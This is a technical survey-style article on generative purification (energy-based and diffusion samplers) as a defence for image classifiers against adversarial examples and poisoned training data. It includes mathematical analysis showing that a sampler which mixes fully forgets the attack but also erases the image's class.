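# Removing adversarial examples and poisons with generative purification, and why full mixing defeats it

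## Adversarial examples, poisoned data and generative purifiers

Generative purification is a way to protect a machine-learning classifier, in most of the research an image classifier, from data that an attacker has tampered with. The defender trains a generative model to learn what ordinary images look like, then uses it to alter each suspect image slightly, usually with some randomness, before passing it to the classifier. Defenders can also purify a training set this way before they train a classifier on it. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes while keeping the subject of the image, such as a cat or a truck, recognisable. However, altering an image enough to remove every trace of an attack can also remove the features that identify its subject.

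### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a network labels a photograph "panda" and gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical to a person. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x of m pixel values between 0 and 1, they looked for the shortest change r that made the network f output a chosen wrong label l:

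minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

They succeeded on every image they tried, and many of the results also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

Adversarial changes fool a classifier far more because of their direction than their size. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the same researchers added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced it to 0%. A purifier can therefore disturb an image much more than the attacker did, as long as its own disturbance is not in the attacker's direction.

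Later work fixes the attacker's budget in advance. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a set S of allowed changes and lets the attacker pick the δ in S that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. Two budgets are common. The first caps the change to any pixel value, usually at 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, or about 3% of the range. The second caps the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, which is also enough to move three values all the way from 0 to 1.

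In *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence fell from 95.3% on clean images to 0% under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 8/255.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot access the input at test time may still have access to the training data. A poison is a training example altered so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Poisons come in three kinds, with different aims.

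A triggered backdoor makes a model give a wrong answer when its input contains a mark the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limits when they had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on signs without the sticker dropped by less than 1%, so a test on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to alter both the training data and the input.

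Triggerless targeted poisons need no change at test time. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a target t, say one picture of an airplane, and an ordinary picture b of a frog. Writing φ(x) for the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, they compute the poison

p = argmin over x of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

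The first term moves p close to the airplane in the network's feature space. The second keeps p looking like the frog, so an honest annotator correctly labels it "frog", which is why the attack is called "clean-label". When the victim retrains the last layer, the class boundary shifts to put p on the frog side, and the nearby airplane tends to be classified as a frog too.

The third kind of poison stops a model from learning. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) searches, within 8/255, for noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, the reverse of the usual attack. The network then gets its low loss from the noise and learns almost nothing from the picture. One common network reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after clean training and about 20% after training on such images. The method was meant to let people treat their photographs before posting them,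 to keep companies from training face recognition on them. A purifier that removes this kind of poison can therefore also be used against the people who added it.

A purifier changes only the pixels of an image. It can blur a trigger or weaken the perturbation that links a poisoned frog image to the target airplane, but it can't correct a label that the attacker has also falsified.

### Why purification appealed

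The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formalised this as finding the parameters that minimise the worst loss the attacker can cause, averaged over the data. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their strongest attack at 8/255, a large advance in 2017. But the defender must retrain the classifier, which takes more computation than ordinary training, and the protection mostly covers the kind of attack used in training.

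Purification was meant to avoid both problems. The generative model learns from clean images alone, and Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) point out in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* that it is usually trained separately from the classifier and does not need class labels. One purifier could therefore be placed in front of any classifier already in use, and because it never trained on attacks, it could not overfit to a particular one. This argument is sound for attacks made without knowledge of the purifier, but it offers no assurance against an attacker who targets the purifier and the classifier together.

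### Energy-based models and diffusion models

Most of the work on purification by sampling uses one of two generative models. An energy-based model (EBM) gives every image x an energy U(x), which a neural network computes, and sets the density to

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / C

Likely images have low energy. The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and for images nobody can compute it. Langevin sampling gets by without it, because it uses only the slope of U:

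X(k+1) = X(k) − (τ²/2)∇U(X(k)) + τZ(k)

Here τ is a small step size and Z(k) is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step moves the image slightly downhill in energy and adds noise. Without the noise, the image would settle in the nearest energy minimum. The noise keeps the chain moving, so that after enough small steps it visits images roughly in proportion to their density. The chain can start from noise to generate a new image, or from a suspect image to purify it. Training also uses the sampler. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of sampled images, until the two sets match.

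A diffusion model works through noise in a more orderly way. In the version that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use, time t runs from 0 to 1, and the forward process mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

The factor α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0, so that at t = 1 hardly anything but noise remains. The reverse process needs the score, ∇log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of images at noise level t. The score points towards likelier images, and a network s(x, t) learns to estimate it by learning to denoise pictures with a known amount of noise in them. A reverse step of length h is then, to a good approximation,

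x ← x + ½β(t)h · [x + 2s(x, t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

with fresh noise z and with β(t) as the rate at which the forward process adds noise. For an EBM the score is simply −∇U, so the two samplers have the same ingredients: a push towards higher density, and noise. The diffusion model has a separate push for every noise level. To purify with it, the defender runs the forward process from the suspect image only up to a chosen level t*, and then reverses it back to 0.

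### The purifier and its average

Write T(x) for the output of such a purifier on input x. It is random, since two runs on the same image give two different pictures. If f is an ordinary classifier that returns a score for each class, Hill and colleagues define the defended system as the expected classifier

F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

and take the class with the highest average score as its answer. F has no randomness left in it. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, but the mean over H independent runs comes as close as one likes when H is large.

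The average over runs matters because a single run can make an attack look more or less successful than it is. Suppose the system classifies a borderline image correctly in nine runs out of ten. An attack program that tests hundreds of slightly different versions of the image will soon hit a run that fails, and a careless evaluator will count that as a successful attack even though the system is right on average. A lucky run can also hide an attack that has moved the average to the wrong class. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label still varied with about 10 runs but settled on the correct class with about 150. Natural accuracy and robust accuracy are the shares of clean and attacked images, respectively, that the system classifies correctly with the purifier in place. Both mean little unless the evaluator has averaged over enough runs.

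### Three tools for attacking a purifier

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats it as the standard benchmark. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

x ← Π(x + a · sign(∇L(x, y)))

The gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker moves every value by a small amount a in the direction that raises the loss. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back inside.

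The gradient from one run of a random purifier depends mostly on the random choices made in that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many runs, so the attacker increases the loss of the expected classifier. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the method to make physical objects that fool a classifier from a range of viewpoints.

When a purifier has no usable derivative, or one that takes too much memory to compute, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces the purifier with a simpler function only when computing the gradient. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards, computes the gradient of the loss at the purified image T(x), and applies it to the original image x as if the purifier were the identity function. This is reasonable as long as T(x) resembles x, and small errors tend to average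 out over many steps. The approximation is still crude, and later attacks compute exact gradients even through long samplers.

### PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and hidden gradients

Two early purifiers appeared at ICLR 2018. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) based *PixelDefend* on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie where the density of natural images is low. They tested this with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and found that even changes of 3% systematically lowered an image's likelihood. PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. An exact search is infeasible, so it goes through the pixels in order and gives each the most likely value within 16 colour steps of its original value.

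On CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed colour values by up to 8 steps, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy against the strongest attack tested from 0% to 46%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Combined with adversarial training, it reached 70% against that attack. Song and colleagues already warned that too large a search distance would turn every input into the same most probable image, erasing its class, so most inputs would be misclassified.

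Defense-GAN, by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short random vector z into an image. Given an input x, it uses gradient descent from several random starts to find the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², then passes G(z) to the classifier. The generator is trained only on clean images, so its output should not reproduce the adversarial part of x. Both teams thought their systems were hard to attack end to end. Song and colleagues had tried it on theirs, but the gradients vanished, and ten hours of computing on 100 images produced no successful attacks. Samangouei and colleagues listed the difficulty of differentiating through their descent loop among the method's advantages.

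Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the difficulty of attacking a defence with gradients is poor evidence that it is robust. Gradient attacks can fail because the gradients are missing or wrong, are random, or vanish or explode in a long computation, even though adversarial examples still exist. Seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defences they examined relied on this effect. Using BPDA, EOT and related methods, they broke six of these completely and one partially. PixelDefend's accuracy under attack fell from 46% to 9%, and adding it to an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

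They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than an iterative one. Some defenders came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence does not hide gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that a random defence can hide gradients without showing these signs. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a later attack may lower.

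Defense-GAN was the only one of these defenses to keep some robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, images G(z) that were very close to a clean image but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged and have no robustness. The real version has some because its search for the best z is inexact, so it shifts these images too. The BPDA attack that worked on it succeeded only 45% of the time. These examples also count against the hypothesis behind PixelDefend, since they show that an image can be typical of a generative model's outputs and still be adversarial. A purifier that samples does not have this particular weakness, because Langevin noise moves every image, likely or not, away from where the attacker put it.

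## Why a sampler that reaches its steady state forgets an attack

An image may still carry the attack after Langevin noise has changed it. Hill and colleagues give a stronger reason to expect purification to work. Langevin sampling is a Markov chain, meaning that each state depends only on the previous one and fresh randomness. After enough steps, the chain approaches its steady state and produces images with the same probabilities wherever it started. The output then contains no information about the starting image, so an attack that exists only in that image is gone.

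### The argument and its guarantee

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The density p that the model has learned matches the density of clean images.
2. The sampler converges to p from any starting image.
3. The defender runs the sampler for enough steps to get close to p.
4. The attack can affect the output only through the starting image.

If all four hold, the classifier receives what is in effect a fresh natural image, whatever the attacker did. To turn this into a guarantee, write P_x for the distribution of the purifier's output T(x), and TV(P, Q) for the total variation distance between two distributions. This is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For any classifier f, any answer y and any perturbation δ,

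|Pr[f(T(x + δ)) = y] − Pr[f(T(x)) = y]| ≤ TV(P_x, P_{x+δ}) ≤ TV(P_x, p) + TV(p, P_{x+δ})

The first inequality follows from the definition of total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. Here the event is that the purified image is one that f labels y. The second inequality is the triangle inequality, with p as the intermediate distribution. If the sampler converges and runs long enough, both terms on the right are small.

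If the classifier labels a clean image correctly in 90% of runs and the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.004, it labels the attacked copy correctly in at least 89.6% of runs. The expected classifier F has a similar guarantee. If f returns probabilities, each average score changes by at most the total variation distance, so a class that leads by more than twice that distance keeps its lead. Hill and colleagues instead average raw scores, which can span a much wider range, so the distance must be proportionally smaller.

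The bound does not depend on how the attacker found δ, so it covers adaptive attacks as well as unknown ones. Exact gradients, unlimited computing time and complete knowledge of the purifier and the classifier would not help. However, the bound holds only if the attacker chooses δ before the purifier draws its noise. Athalye and colleagues evaluate random defences under the same rule, where the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the draws. An attacker who could predict the draws would be attacking a deterministic function, and the bound would not apply.

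The inequality holds whether or not p matches clean images, so a sampler with a useless steady state forgets its start just as well as one with a realistic steady state. The match matters for accuracy, because a classifier trained on photographs needs purified images that look like photographs. The inequality guarantees only that the attack does not change the answer. This is true even of a δ that turns a cat into a truck, so a sampler that forgets its start completely also loses the image's class.

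### The data processing inequality

Information about the start can only be lost during sampling, and no later step can restore it. This is the data processing inequality, which *Fast Convergence of Φ-Divergence Along the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm and Proximal Sampler* (2024) states for a broad family of ways to measure how far apart two distributions are:

D(μQ ‖ νQ) ≤ D(μ ‖ ν)

Here μ and ν are two distributions, and Q is any random transformation whose result depends only on its input and fresh randomness. The inequality also holds for total variation distance. Each Langevin step is such a transformation, so the outputs for x and x + δ never become easier to tell apart as sampling continues. The classifier is also such a transformation, so however sensitive it is, it cannot distinguish the outputs better than their total variation distance allows.

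*On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Liang, Mitra and Wibisono, 2024) studies the same loss using mutual information, which is zero only when two random quantities are independent. If an attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to perturb an image, the mutual information between the coin and the sampler's state never increases from one step to the next.

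A sampling step can leave the divergence between two starting distributions unchanged. An invertible step loses no information, and a sufficiently small gradient step without noise is usually invertible. Showing that a sampler forgets therefore requires a strong data processing inequality, in which each step multiplies the divergence by a factor below 1. Liang and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the starting point and the current sample falls exponentially when the energy curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. In their Gaussian example with curvature α, it falls like e^(−2αt). For pure noise with no energy gradient, it falls only like 1/t, because the noise gradually obscures the starting point but nothing pulls different starting points together.

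Once a chain's dependence on its starting point has begun to fade for every possible start, it shrinks exponentially. *Resolving the Mixing Time of the Langevin Algorithm to its Stationary Distribution* (2022) uses a standard fact about the largest total variation distance between the chain's distributions from any two starts. If that distance has dropped to 1/4 after K steps, it is at most 1/16 after 2K steps and 1/1,024 after 5K, so most of the difficulty lies in reaching 1/4.

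### A Gaussian example

For one simple energy, the exact answer fits in a few lines. Let

U(x) = κ‖x‖²/2

where the curvature κ measures how steeply the energy rises away from its minimum. Hill and colleagues run their purifier for K = 1,500 steps with τ = 0.01. With this energy, each step multiplies the image by a = 1 − τ²κ/2 and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. After K steps, a start at x has become a Gaussian with mean a^K x and variance

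s² = τ²(1 − a^(2K)) / (1 − a²)

in every coordinate. A start at x + δ gives the same spread around a mean that lies a^K δ away. The total variation distance between the two is then

TV = 2Φ(r/2) − 1, with r = a^K‖δ‖/s

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For small r this is about r/√(2π), or 0.4r, as *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes for Gaussians with unit variance.

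Let the attacker shift each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, so that ‖δ‖ = 1.74. The outcome depends heavily on κ:

| Curvature κ | Share of the shift left after 1,500 steps | Noise per pixel value (s) | Total variation distance | Steps needed for a distance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.37 | 0.97 | about 85,000 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.28 | 0.86 | about 10,800 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.10 | 0.004 | about 1,300 |

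With κ = 1, the shift that remains in each pixel value is about 0.03, far below the noise of 0.37, and nobody looking at the picture would notice it. But a test that uses the attacker's direction could tell clean from attacked outputs almost every time, because it adds up 3,072 such shifts while the noise in different coordinates partly cancels. If the attacker had shifted only one pixel value by 8/255, the distance would be 0.03 instead of 0.97. Whether a sampler forgets an attack therefore depends on curvature and dimension as well as the number of steps.

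At a distance of 0.97, the bound no longer protects the classifier, though the attack could still fail if the classifier happens to ignore the direction in which the two outputs differ. It would be optimistic to assume this of an ordinary image classifier, which reacts strongly to particular directions.

The example at κ = 100 also shows that the guarantee can overestimate the distance between the two outputs, because it adds their distances from the steady state. For a typical image, each output is still about 0.012 from the steady state, so the sum is about 0.025. The outputs are actually 0.004 apart, because the attack is much smaller than the image and its traces fade below the noise sooner. A sampler can therefore remove the effect of a small perturbation while its output still depends on the image.

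### How the time to forget depends on dimension

Convergence in high dimension can be surprisingly sudden. Chafaï and Fathi (2024), in *On cutoff via rigidity for high-dimensional curved diffusions*, study the continuous-time version of Langevin sampling for a class of convex energies that includes the Gaussian. They take the worst start within a distance of the centre that grows like √d, where d is the dimension. As d grows, the total variation distance to the steady state stays close to 1 until about time

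t = log(d) / (2κ)

and then drops to nearly 0. One Langevin step advances this clock by τ²/2. For 3,072 dimensions and τ = 0.01, the drop comes after about 80,000 steps if κ = 1 and about 800 if κ = 100. A run of 1,500 steps is either nearly useless by this measure or more than enough, and a defender who stops at half the required time does not get half the protection.

*Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) gives the general pattern behind such results. A constant that depends on the density sets the exponential rate of convergence, and the initial distance from the steady state determines how much extra time a bad start adds. In well-studied model problems, that distance is often exponential in d when measured by the chi-squared divergence, but only proportional to d when measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Since convergence is exponential, the required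 time grows with the logarithm of the initial distance, which means like d for chi-squared and like log d for KL. A purifier starts from a single image, for which both divergences are infinite, so the analysis can begin only after the noise has spread that image out.

The curvature of an image density varies with direction. The density is probably steep in directions that would turn a photograph into static and much flatter in directions in which photographs commonly differ, such as brightness. In a Gaussian, the sampler shrinks a perturbation faster along axes with higher curvature κ. After 1,500 steps, the part along an axis with κ = 100 has almost vanished, while 93% of the part along an axis with κ = 1 remains. The sampler removes much of any random damage, which is spread over all axes, but an attacker who knows the energy can put the whole perturbation budget into the flattest directions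 that still affect the classifier.

### How well the premises hold

Run length is the weakest of the four premises. Hill and colleagues say that their samples keep some dependence on the initial image at any practical run length. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) gives an idea of how much. Du, Hill and Cai attacked an energy-based purifier on CIFAR-10 using exact gradients through every sampling step. With 50 purification runs per image, accuracy was 85.7% on clean images and 6.1% on images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255.

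With a single run per image, the reported accuracy was 72.2% on clean images and 7.8% on attacked ones, a drop of about 64 percentage points. Under the guarantee, this drop cannot exceed the average total variation distance between the purifier's outputs for clean and attacked images. That distance was therefore at least about 0.64, which means the sampler had not forgotten its starting image. The true distance was probably larger, because a classifier rarely makes full use of the difference between two distributions.

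Whether the attack enters only through the starting point depends on the sampler's design. In an early test of energy-based models as a defence, *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) ran 10 sampling steps but kept the result within 0.03 of the input. The input therefore affects every step by limiting where the sampler can go. Hill and colleagues object that this limit preserves part of the attack however long the sampler runs.

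A rough calculation suggests that a sampler confined near its input can reach its steady state without forgetting an attack. If the energy were flat, the steady state would be uniform over a box that extends 0.03 to either side of each input value. If an attack shifts every value by 8/255, the boxes for the clean and attacked images overlap by just under half their width along each axis. Over 3,072 axes, they share almost none of their volume. The two images therefore have different steady states, with a total variation distance of almost 1. Keeping a purified image close to its input is an obvious way to preserve its content, but it removes the guarantee that the sampler will forget the attack.

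Langevin sampling never converges exactly to p, because its steps have finite size. Liang and colleagues point out that with a fixed step size, the chain settles into a distribution slightly different from its target. In the Gaussian example, its variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − τ²κ/4), or 0.25% for κ = 100. Over 3,072 dimensions, that error puts the sampler's steady state at a total variation distance of about 0.04 from p, ten times the distance of 0.004 between the clean and attacked outputs. The sampler still forgets the attack, because both starts approach the same slightly wrong distribution, and the bound holds equally well with that distribution in place of p.

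The remaining premise, that p matches clean images, is only approximately true and has been badly wrong in practice. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) found that the steady states of the earlier models it examined consisted of oversaturated images with much lower energy than real photographs. A purifier built on such a model would forget attacks, but the classifier would receive images unlike its training data.

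### Moving to likelier images is a different claim

Papers on purification often combine the forgetting argument with an independent one, that adversarial images are improbable and the sampler moves them back to where natural images are common. Hill and colleagues give this as their first justification and attribute it to earlier work, including PixelDefend.

A purifier can make an image more likely without forgetting where it started. Noiseless gradient descent on a Gaussian's energy increases the density at every step, but after any finite number of steps, two different starting images still give different outputs, and the total variation distance between them is exactly 1. Forgetting can also make an image less likely. If the Gaussian sampler starts at the energy minimum, which is the most probable point, its average energy rises to d/2 at the steady state, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image.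 Typical samples lie away from the peak because there is much more volume there.

The likeliest images are also not especially natural. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images with the highest density under diffusion models and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. For a model of 256 × 256 pixel faces, log-density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by its size after compression, and simpler images had higher density. A purifier that only moved images to higher density would therefore wipe out detail.

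### Energies of natural and adversarial images

There is only modest direct evidence that adversarial images are improbable under a purifier's own density. Hill and colleagues compared the energies of natural, adversarial and noise images under their model and found that adversarial images tend to have marginally higher energy than natural ones. They take this as evidence that the attack moves images out of the region where natural images lie.

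The Gaussian example suggests a less encouraging reading of the small rise in energy. In that example, the energies of clean images have a standard deviation of about 39, whatever the curvature κ. A shift δ of 8/255 in every value, in a direction unrelated to the image, raises the energy by κ‖δ‖²/2 on average. This is 1.5 for κ = 1, well within the natural spread, and 151 for κ = 100, nearly four standard deviations. A small rise therefore suggests low curvature along the attack, which also makes forgetting slow. Real energies are not quadratic, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the small rise is at best weak support for the forgetting argument.

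Even without an attack, natural images differ greatly in probability. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trains a model to estimate an image's log-probability, including the normalising constant, and finds that both probability and local dimensionality vary considerably with the image's content. A slightly raised energy may therefore mean only that the picture is busy.

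PixelCNN, the model behind PixelDefend, separated clean and attacked images more clearly, typically giving attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower. When Song and colleagues ranked each image's likelihood among those of the training images, the ranks of clean test images were spread almost evenly, as expected, but those of attacked images were not. Random changes of the same maximum size also lowered the likelihood, though they reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. Low likelihood is thus a sign that someone has disturbed the pixels, but it does not single out the part of the disturbance that fools the classifier.

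Other researchers compute an energy from the classifier's own class scores, treating the classifier as an energy-based model. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (2024), Mirza, Briglia and colleagues found that untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, produce images with lower energy than the originals. Under the model, these images are more typical than real data. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, raised the energy instead. Their wider comparison, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), covered ten attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and the energy shift again varied with the attack. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that clean and adversarial images have nearly indistinguishable energies under adversarially trained classifiers.

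These energies come from the network under attack, so they do not show what energies a separately trained purifier would assign to the same images. They do show that adversarial images do not always have high energy. Whether they do depends on the attack and on the model used to measure the energy.

### Adversarial examples that look typical

The attack on Defense-GAN showed that some adversarial examples are not improbable. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) demonstrates this in a toy problem where the set of possible data, called the data manifold, is known exactly. It trains networks to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Networks with an error rate below 1 in 10 million still had adversarial examples close to most correctly classified points, even when the search was confined to the spheres. The paper also proves that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction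 of the sphere is vulnerable to changes of size proportional to 1/√n in n dimensions.

For images, researchers have to approximate the manifold with a generative model. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) did so and found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, as PixelDefend assumes, but that an attacker who searches along the manifold can find others on it. The paper links robustness against these on-manifold examples to ordinary generalisation, so they behave more like normal test errors that an attacker has deliberately searched for.

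Adversarial examples also appear to be harder to find among natural images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) compared attacks that could use any image within the budget with attacks restricted to images that a generative model can produce. Robustly trained classifiers resisted the restricted attacks much better. A purifier that returned every input to the natural images would therefore still be useful, because the attacker would have fewer images to choose from.

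Semantic adversarial examples are not limited to small pixel changes. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) uses an energy-based model to describe which images keep the meaning of a given original, then searches those images for one the classifier gets wrong. Its MNIST experiment made 1,800 examples per method against an adversarially trained network, with settings chosen so that about 90% of them kept the original digit's meaning. Five people then classified the images. Such an image can differ from the original in many pixels and still be a plausible handwritten digit, so a purifier that looks for improbable inputs has nothing to correct.

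The forgetting argument covers these cases because the bound holds for any δ, whether or not x + δ is a likely image. Larger changes only take somewhat longer to fade. In the Gaussian example with κ = 100, a shift ten times as large needs about 460 extra steps to fade to the same level. But the sampler treats large changes the same whether they preserve the meaning or alter it, and the difference between two digits may be no larger than the attack.

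## Why full mixing also erases the class, and what a shorter run can keep

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can erase the class if it runs too long. They call the steady-state property "too extreme" for a purifier, because a fully mixed chain jumps between the modes of different classes. Their defence therefore depends on stopping the sampler after it has removed the attack but before it erases the class.

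### Accuracy after full mixing

At full mixing, the purifier's output T(x) has the same distribution p for every image x, so the expected classifier F gives every image the same answer. With ten balanced classes, its accuracy is exactly 10%, and no attack can lower it. Retraining the classifier on purified images would not help, since they contain no information about the originals.

Mutual information shows how the class disappears along the way. Let X be a random image and Y its label. The label can influence the classifier's answer only through the image, so the data processing inequality gives

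I(Y; f(T(X))) ≤ I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(X; T(X))

Liang and colleagues track the quantity on the right along a Langevin chain, and they want it to fall quickly. They define a chain's independence time as the number of steps before it yields another approximately independent sample. A statistician who averages over samples wants this time to be short. Purification also requires information about the attack to fade that fast, but information about the class must last much longer.

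An image's class takes very little information to specify. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is 90% accurate on ten balanced classes needs at least 2.5 bits of information about the label, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits. A purifier can therefore discard nearly everything in the image, as long as it keeps the few bits that identify the class.

For two images, a simple formula links accuracy to the total variation distance. Let x and x′ be equally likely images of different classes, and let A be the set of purified images that the classifier assigns to the class of x. Its accuracy is

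½P_x(A) + ½(1 − P_x′(A)) = ½ + ½(P_x(A) − P_x′(A)) ≤ (1 + TV(P_x, P_x′)) / 2

This is the two-point case of Le Cam's inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives from a more general bound. When the distance is 0, no classifier can do better than guessing.

The guarantee against attacks relied on every output being close to the steady state p, but outputs that close to p are also nearly useless for classification. If the outputs for x and x′ are both within η of p, they are within 2η of each other, and accuracy on the pair is at most ½ + η. In the Gaussian example with κ = 100, the output for a typical image was about 0.012 from the steady state after 1,500 steps, so no classifier could tell two such images apart with more than about 51% accuracy.

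### A path from one class to another

A less extreme purifier might forget every change within the attack budget and still preserve the larger differences between classes. The triangle inequality shows that this is impossible if the purifier has to forget small changes to every conceivable image. Blend a cat x into a truck x′ in n steps, each small enough to be an allowed attack, and call the successive images x₀ = x, x₁, ..., xₙ = x′. Then

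TV(P_x, P_x′) ≤ TV(P_x₀, P_x₁) + ... + TV(P_xₙ₋₁, P_xₙ)

For a classifier to tell the purified cat from the purified truck with 90% accuracy, the left side must be at least 0.8, so at least one of the n steps must change the output distribution by 0.8/n or more.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 32 steps of 8/255 connect any two images, and one of those steps must change the output by at least 0.025. Some images of different classes are close enough to connect in far fewer steps. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, and the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart. Seven steps of at most 8/255 cover a distance of 0.212, so a purifier that keeps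 the closest training pair distinguishable at 90% accuracy must change its output by at least 0.11 in one of those steps.

However, the sensitive step need not start from a natural image. The midpoint between a photo of a cat and a photo of a truck is a double exposure, which hardly anyone would submit to a classifier. A purifier's output could change abruptly there and still be unaffected by small changes to real photographs.

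Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can do the equivalent. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. An attack smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays correct. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit of 8/255.

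*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by calculating the smallest error that any classifier must make under attack. On CIFAR-10 images, this bound stays at zero up to a budget of about 0.2. At a budget of 0.5, no classifier can do better than chance on two classes, because the attacker can turn any two images into the same image.

Both measurements cover particular collections of images, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, contains a duplicated picture with conflicting labels, which no purifier could resolve. The classifier in the proof also requires access to every image that a class can contain, so the proof shows that robust classifiers exist but not how to train one. The path argument still allows a useful purifier, as long as its output changes abruptly only in the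 gaps between classes.

### Fast mixing within a mode, slow mixing between modes

A density with well-separated modes has gaps of this kind. Hill and colleagues rely on metastability, a concept they take from the mathematicians Anton Bovier and Frank den Hollander. A metastable sampler mixes quickly within a mode but moves between modes very rarely. If all the images in a mode belong to one class, a run of intermediate length can erase the differences among them, including the attack, and leave the class intact. The defence therefore depends on slow mixing between modes, which is usually considered a serious defect in a sampler.

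*Fast Conditional Mixing of MCMC Algorithms for Non-log-concave Distributions* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a sampler can mix quickly within a region even when it mixes slowly across the whole distribution. The paper takes the sampler's distribution conditional on being in a region S and compares it with the target density restricted to S. The main condition is that the restricted density satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes Langevin sampling converge exponentially fast and typically holds around a single peak. Then either the sampler has little probability of being in S, or its distribution within S is close to the correct one. The time this takes grows polynomially with the dimension, even for some mixtures of Gaussians in which mixing across all modes can take exponentially long.

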